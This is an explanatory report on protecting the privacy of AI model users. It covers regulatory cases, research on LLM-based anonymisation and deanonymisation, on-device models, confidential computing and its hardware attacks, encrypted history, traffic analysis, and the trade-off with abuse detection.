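A 2025 ruling by the EU court weakened the objection that disclosure would force companies to reveal trade secrets. The case concerned an Austrian woman who was refused a phone contract after an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of how the system had used her data. If the company claims a trade secret, a court or regulator must weigh that claim against the person's right to an explanation. However, the ruling concerns automated decisions with serious effects,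 and choosing which advert or answer to show someone will usually not qualify.

Testing reliability is a harder problem. To show that its political guesses are accurate, a company would have to collect many users' real political opinions, which Article 9 is meant to discourage. The proposal also does more for people whom a model misjudges than for those it judges correctly, although an accurate guess puts a dissident in more danger. For political opinions, banning guesses made without consent seems to protect people better than giving them a right to well-founded guesses.

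### Cases against assistant providers

Regulators have so far pursued AI companies over matters other than inferred political opinions. Italy's data-protection authority made OpenAI suspend ChatGPT there for about a month in 2023, and in December 2024 it fined the company €15 million, partly for training on personal data without a proper legal basis. OpenAI challenged the fine in court. In January 2025 the same authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data. That April, Ireland's regulator opened an inquiry into the use of Europeans' public posts on X to train Grok.

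In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and xAI, to explain how their companion chatbots affect children and how the companies use or share personal information from conversations. The FTC issued the orders as part of a study, without accusing the companies of breaking the law.

The closest case to a wrong political label is a complaint about a false statement. In March 2025 noyb complained to Norway's regulator on behalf of a man whom ChatGPT had described as the murderer of two of his children, arguing that OpenAI had broken the GDPR's requirement that personal data be accurate. The man discovered the error by asking ChatGPT about himself, but a user with a hidden political label may have no reason to ask.

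## Technical ways to keep chats unreadable to others

If a company gives a user a hidden political label, the user has to trust the company to follow the law, because it can read every chat and the user can't see what it does with them. Technical methods reduce the need for that trust by limiting who can read the chats. They range from rewriting a message before sending it to running the assistant on the user's own computer, but each still leaves the chat readable to somebody.

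### Rewriting the text

Deleting names and self-descriptions doesn't hide much, as Zaman and Garimella found with ChatGPT histories. In 2023, Staab and colleagues found that a model could still infer age and location after a commercial tool had removed the obvious identifiers. In *Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers* (2024), Staab, Vero and colleagues tried using language models to find the clues that such tools miss.

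Their method uses two models. The first infers the writer's traits from the text and explains its reasoning, and the second uses that explanation to rewrite the revealing passages. The process repeats on the new version until the first model can infer nothing more or a fixed number of rounds is reached. In one of their examples, someone writes that the "left shark thing" was hilarious and that they walked by to see it live after their final exams. An ordinary filter would find no place name to remove, but "left shark" is a nickname from the halftime show of the 2015 Super Bowl, which was held in Glendale, Arizona, so a model can infer that the writer lived there.

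The researchers tested this on 426 Reddit profiles. GPT-4 inferred 86.7% of the traits correctly from the original text, 66.3% after Microsoft's commercial filter had masked it, and 41.6% after five rounds of rewriting. In a separate test, 50 people rated how much of the original meaning remained, from 0 to 1. The rewritten texts scored 0.73 and the filtered ones 0.47. Scores fell with each extra round of rewriting, from 0.79 after the first to 0.67 after the third.

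If the rewriter is GPT-4, the user has to send OpenAI the text they want to keep private. Running the rewriter on the user's own computer avoids this, but *Look Twice before You Leap* (2025) warns that such methods tend to ruin the text when the local model is small. In *GRASP* (2026), Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh trained an 8-billion-parameter model, small enough to run on a good laptop, to do the guessing, rewriting and quality checks itself. They tested it on 723 comments by the invented people in SynthPAI, using a stronger model, GLM-5, as the observer and to judge whether the rewrites kept the original meaning.

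| Version of the text | Traits guessed correctly | Meaning kept (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 62% | 1.00 |
| Microsoft's filter | 61% | 0.94 |
| Rewritten with Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37% | 0.76 |
| GRASP, best balance | 26% | 0.61 |
| GRASP, most private | 20% | 0.42 |

The local model hid more than Claude did, but it lost a considerable amount of the meaning. It is also slow, taking about 14 seconds per round on a single comment.

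One of their experiments showed that a rewrite can fool one observer but fail against another. When they rewarded the model only for making the observer guess wrongly, it learned to disguise clues from the observer it was trained against, but GLM-5 could still detect them. They got better results by penalising the model whenever the observer made a confident guess, right or wrong, which pushed it to delete the clues. This is a general weakness of rewriting, because users can't know which model an observer will use, and an observer who keeps the text can try again with a better model in a few years.

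#### Would it hide someone's politics?

Neither experiment covered political views. Ghiasvand and Sehatbakhsh say that adding them would require producing new training data and retraining the model. Results for other traits give mixed hints about political views.

Broad traits are hard to hide because guessing them correctly takes little evidence. After three rounds of rewriting in the 2024 study, GPT-4 identified the writer's city in only 1.3% of cases but the country in 46%. *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (2026) argues that rewriting is weakest for traits with few possible values, such as gender and income level. GRASP's results support this for income, which GLM-5 guessed correctly 56% of the time before rewriting and 54% after the most private version. But GLM-5's accuracy on gender fell from 88% to 25%, which is below chance, so it must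 often have given no guess or been misled.

In a two-party country, an observer could guess a writer's party correctly about half the time even after perfect rewriting, and more often in a city where most people vote the same way. The subject of a text can also reveal something about the writer after every direct clue has been removed. Staab and colleagues removed every reference to the writer's sex from a text about shades of lipstick, and the model still guessed correctly that she was a woman.

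Another approach is to mislead the observer. *IncogniText* (2024) rewrites a text so that the observer infers a chosen false value, for example that a 30-year-old writer is 45. A dissident could try to look like a government supporter this way. However, a false label can be as dangerous as a true one if a different observer reads the text, and false details can make an assistant's answers worse.

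#### Questions that need their details

A question to an assistant must still get a useful answer after it is rewritten, whereas a forum post only has to remain readable. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Privacy-Utility Trade-off in LLM Interactions*, built a small model that runs on the user's machine. It lists the sensitive statements in a message and decides whether to keep, remove or replace each one. It then sends the edited message to the assistant and puts the missing details back into the reply.

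Suppose the Chicago illustrator writes that she is a freelancer organising a march of 200 people against a new immigration law, and asks whether she needs a permit. The small model could drop her job and the law without harming the answer. It would have to keep the city, the march and its size, so the company would still learn that someone in Chicago was asking about a march.

On 200 test messages, a judging model rated answers from the system's more lenient setting at least as good as the originals 86.8% of the time. The strict setting still let through 40.5% of the sensitive statements, partly because the small model missed many of them. Fake replacements worked well when the user wanted to see how a calculation is done, but badly when the task depended on the facts. For example, an assistant given an invented illness will give advice about the wrong illness.

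*Need to Know* (2026) reports a similar loss of usefulness for another system that rewrites questions before a cloud model sees them. At best, answers to the rewritten questions averaged 80.5 points for usefulness, compared with 89.8 for answers to the unprotected questions. Usefulness fell most on medical questions, where the answer often depends on the private detail.

Hiding what a person intends is even harder, because people usually say what they want help for. *Ask Without Telling* (2026) describes a system that turns a problem into mathematics, puts it in an unrelated story, and translates the cloud model's advice back to the original problem. This could work for planning deliveries of medical supplies, since the same calculations would apply to parcels, but not for the march permit, because the answer depends on Chicago's rules.

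#### Who wrote it

Rewriting a message also doesn't hide which account sent it. It can hide only the details from the company that runs the assistant, but it could protect users if someone else gets hold of logs without names.

Masking names is becoming less protective as models learn to search the web. Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, built 822 simulated interviews around people who had introduced themselves publicly on Reddit and asked models to name the person behind each one. They tested defences on the 143 interviews in which at least one of 12 model set-ups had identified the person. After a standard tool masked the remaining names, at least one set-up still identified the person in 85.3% of these interviews. Some models could also name people without searching, using information from their training.

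These people had put a lot about themselves online, so the figure is far too high for ordinary users. Wen and Li found 43 probable matches (3.4%) among 1,250 real interviews that Anthropic had published without names, but they had no way to confirm them. Deleting the phrases that gave people away helped more than masking names. Wen and Li trained a small model on records of successful searches to recognise these phrases, and cutting them, about 2.6% of the text, reduced the average success rate from 75% to 35%.

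### Running the model on the user's device

With on-device processing, the model runs on the user's own phone or computer and the text never reaches a company. No company then has a log that a court could order it to keep, advertisers could use or the police could request. The main drawback is a weaker model.

Phones have the tightest limits. In June 2026, Apple announced two models for its devices. One has 3 billion parameters. The other has 20 billion but uses only 1 to 4 billion at a time, keeps the rest in the phone's storage, and needs Apple's most powerful chips.

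Laptops and desktop computers can run much larger models. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026) compares the best free model that would fit on the most expensive MacBook Pro in May 2024 and in May 2026. The best model's score on a widely used index of model ability rose from 10 to 47, although the laptop's memory had not grown. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in August 2025 that a gaming graphics card costing under $2,500 could run models as good as the best from 6 to 12 months earlier. The real gap may be somewhat longer, because developers often tune small models to do well on tests. Epoch AI also found that the best downloadable models of any size trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months in early 2026, but the largest downloadable models need far more memory than a home computer has.

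A model that is a year behind would be good enough for most of what people ask assistants, such as explaining a Taylor Swift song or drafting a letter of complaint to a mayor. The illustrator's permit question is harder because the rules may have changed since the model was trained. The model would have to look them up, which would send her search query to a search engine that can keep it.

Many apps also pass difficult requests to a server. Apple sends complex reasoning, and tasks that involve using other software, to a model in Google's data centres. Apple's developer tools let an app use the model on the phone, Apple's servers, or outside models such as Claude and Gemini, so an app may send text off the phone even if the phone has its own model. The EFF guide suggests looking in each program's settings for headings such as "Integrations" or "Linked Apps" and removing access the user no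 longer wants.

Anyone who has the unlocked device, including a thief, a partner or the police, can still read a local chat history. Users who wrongly believe their chats are completely private may also write things they would never type into ChatGPT.

### Confidential computing

A large model can't answer a question without processing it in readable form, so ordinary end-to-end encryption, which keeps messages unreadable to the service that carries them, would stop the assistant from working. Confidential computing is meant to provide nearly the same protection by running the model on a server whose hardware is designed to prevent the server's operator from reading the chats.

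Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, which the company described in 2024, is the most fully documented version for consumers. A request goes through these steps:

1. The user's phone gets a list of available servers. Each server supplies a certificate and a signed fingerprint of the software it is running, a process called attestation.
2. The phone checks the fingerprint against a public log of approved software. It refuses to send anything to a server that doesn't match.
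3. The phone encrypts the request so that only a small group of checked servers can open it.
4. The request travels through a relay that another company runs, which hides the phone's internet address from Apple. A single-use credential shows that the request is genuine without identifying the user.
5. A server decrypts the request, runs the model and returns the answer.
6. The server deletes the request. It has no remote login for Apple's engineers and no general-purpose logging, and it discards its storage keys whenever it restarts.

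Apple also publishes the software so that outside researchers can inspect it. This is better than an ordinary promise to delete data, which users have to take on trust. If a government ordered Apple to copy requests, Apple would have to change the software, and phones would reject the new version unless it appeared in the public log. The protection depends on researchers examining each new version, which takes time and skill.

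Trail of Bits, a security company, pointed out in a 2024 review that Apple can fulfill its promise to keep nothing only if it uses these servers to answer requests and not to train models. Apple has since said it does not train its models on users' private data or interactions.

Google announced a similar service, Private AI Compute, in 2025 for features on its Pixel phones. Meta built one called Private Processing so that WhatsApp users could have AI summarise their messages without Meta reading them. Neither launch covered ordinary Gemini or Meta AI chats. Smaller services, such as Confer from Signal co-founder Moxie Marlinspike, offer a whole chatbot on this kind of hardware. They generally rely on downloadable models because the leading labs don't share their best ones, so their users usually get a somewhat weaker assistant.

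#### Attacks on the hardware

In October 2025, researchers from Purdue University and Georgia Tech showed how to defeat the protected hardware that Intel and AMD sell for this purpose. Their attack, TEE.fail, places a small device between a memory chip and its slot to record the encrypted data passing through. According to SC Media, the chips always encrypt the same data in the same way, so an attacker can recognise patterns and eventually extract secret keys.

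The most valuable of these are the attestation keys. An attacker who has them can forge the proof that a server is running approved software, and a user's device would then send its request to a machine whose data others can read. The Hacker News (2025) reports that attackers can also use the keys to compromise Nvidia's protection for AI chips, and that two earlier attacks, Battering RAM and WireTap, had worked only on an older type of memory. Neither Intel nor AMD planned a fix.

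The attack requires physical access to the server and, according to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), control of the core of its operating system. That rules out most thieves, but the company that owns the data centre has both, and so might a security service that can compel the company to cooperate. Confidential computing is supposed to keep both out. It still makes their work harder, because someone has to tamper with particular machines instead of quietly searching a database.

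Apple's design also makes it hard to target one person. The system assigns servers without access to the user's identity, so an attacker who controls one machine gets a small share of requests from unknown people. A state that wanted a particular dissident's chats would have to compromise a large part of the system or seize the dissident's phone.

In June 2026 Apple moved some of its most demanding requests to Google's data centres, where they run on Intel and Nvidia hardware of the kind that TEE.fail attacked. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says the company supplements that hardware's protections with a tamper-evident record of every machine in the service, and requires proof from at least two independent suppliers for the parts that could leak user data. Apple also said it would phase in the full protections during a summer preview, so the first users had less protection than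 the design is meant to provide.

### Encrypting the saved history

A company can also answer questions in the usual way but encrypt the saved conversations with a key that only the user has. Proton, a Swiss company known for encrypted email, does this in its assistant Lumo. OpenAI said in late 2025 that it planned to add similar encryption to ChatGPT.

This protects old chats well. A thief who copied the company's database would get unreadable data, and a court order for past chats would produce the same. If OpenAI had stored its chats this way, it could not have given the New York Times 20 million of them in readable form.

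Encrypted storage does not protect new messages as they arrive, because the company's server has to read each one to reply. A dishonest company could keep a copy at that point, and a government might be able to order an honest company to start copying a particular user's messages. Combining encrypted storage with confidential computing removes most of this risk.

The main drawback of encrypted storage is inconvenience. A user who loses the key loses the history, and features such as memory and search have to run on the user's device. The company also can't use the saved chats to improve its models, which may help explain why encrypted storage is still rare.

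### Guessing the topic from encrypted traffic

Encryption hides the words sent between a user and an assistant, but not the size and timing of the packets that carry them. Assistants usually send their answers a few words at a time, so packet size and timing partly reflect the length of the words and the speed of the model. Someone who can watch the connection, such as an internet provider, a workplace or a state, can train software to recognise the patterns that answers on a particular topic tend to produce.

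Microsoft researchers described an attack of this kind, Whisper Leak, in November 2025. For most of the 28 language models they tested, they could pick out conversations about one chosen subject with high accuracy. OpenAI, Microsoft and some other companies responded by adding random padding to the packets. Padding uses a little more data, and sending words in larger groups makes the answer appear less smoothly.

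Traffic analysis reveals far less than a chat log. The observer has to choose the topic in advance, learns nothing about the user's opinion, and gets many false alarms if few people ask about the subject. But a rough list of names might be enough for a state that wanted to know who was asking about a banned protest. Confidential computing doesn't prevent traffic analysis, because the model's answers still travel over the network. A model that runs entirely on the user's device doesn't send its answers over the network.

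### Reporting only group totals

Anthropic built a system called Clio to learn how people use its assistant, Claude, without staff reading individual chats. Claude first summarises each conversation, with instructions to leave out personal details. Software then groups similar summaries, and Claude writes a description of each group. The system discards groups that contain too few users and checks the remaining descriptions for private information. An analyst might therefore learn that many people ask for help with voter registration, but not who they are.

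Clio protects users from the analyst and from readers of the published results. It doesn't make the chats unreadable, because the company still has them and can give them to the police. For safety investigations, Anthropic has also used a version that lets authorised staff trace a group of chats back to accounts.

Totals can also be sensitive. A report that questions about strikes had tripled in one mining town would identify nobody, but a hostile government could use it to decide where to send its officers.

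### What else becomes unreadable

The strongest argument against unreadable chats is that they would also hide people who use assistants to hurt others. OpenAI could not have reported the Florida man who described a plan to kill his former girlfriend, or sent its many reports of child abuse material, if it could not read users' chats. It also found the Chinese operators who were harassing dissidents by reading the operators' chats, so readable logs helped expose political surveillance in that case.

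Apple's form of confidential computing makes it hard for security teams to find attacks spread over many requests, which Anthropic looks for using its 30-day logs. The server doesn't keep requests or identify who sent them, so it can't link one to another.

A company could run its abuse detection inside the protected server. A classifier there could make the assistant refuse a dangerous request without anyone else reading it or storing a copy. This would preserve much of the protection against people who need the model's help to do harm. It would not help with someone who only describes a planned murder, because warning the police would require sending some of the text outside the server.

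A government could also try to widen any exception for dangerous text. In 2021 Apple proposed checking photos on users' phones for known child abuse images before upload. Critics warned that governments would demand searches for other material, and Apple abandoned the plan the following year. A classifier that reports plans for violence could report calls to demonstrate after a small change to its instructions. If the software were published, outsiders could at least notice the change, which they can't do when an ordinary assistant scans chats.

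Determined abusers can already avoid monitoring by downloading a model, as the Chinese operators appear to have done. Readable chats mainly expose people who are careless or don't expect anyone to look. Those people can still be dangerous, so making all chats unreadable would reduce safety. The loss would be smallest for political conversations, where most of what an observer would find is lawful.

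The table compares the methods against four observers, assuming that each method works as its makers intend.

| Method | Company running the assistant | Police or court with an order to the company | Someone watching the connection | Someone with the unlocked device |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting before sending | Reads the message without some details | Can get the rewritten message | May guess the topic | Can read the original if the device saves it |
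| On-device processing | Gets nothing, unless the app uses a server | Finds nothing to request, with the same exception | Sees no chat traffic | Can read saved chats |
| Confidential computing | Can't read the chat | Finds no stored copy on the server | May guess the topic | Can read saved chats |
| Encrypted history | Reads new messages, not saved ones | Can't read old chats; might get new ones | May guess the topic | Can read saved chats |
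| Group totals only | Still holds the chats, though analysts see only groups | Can get stored chats | May guess the topic | Can read saved chats |
| Padding the traffic | Reads everything | Can get stored chats | Finds the topic much harder to guess | Can read saved chats |
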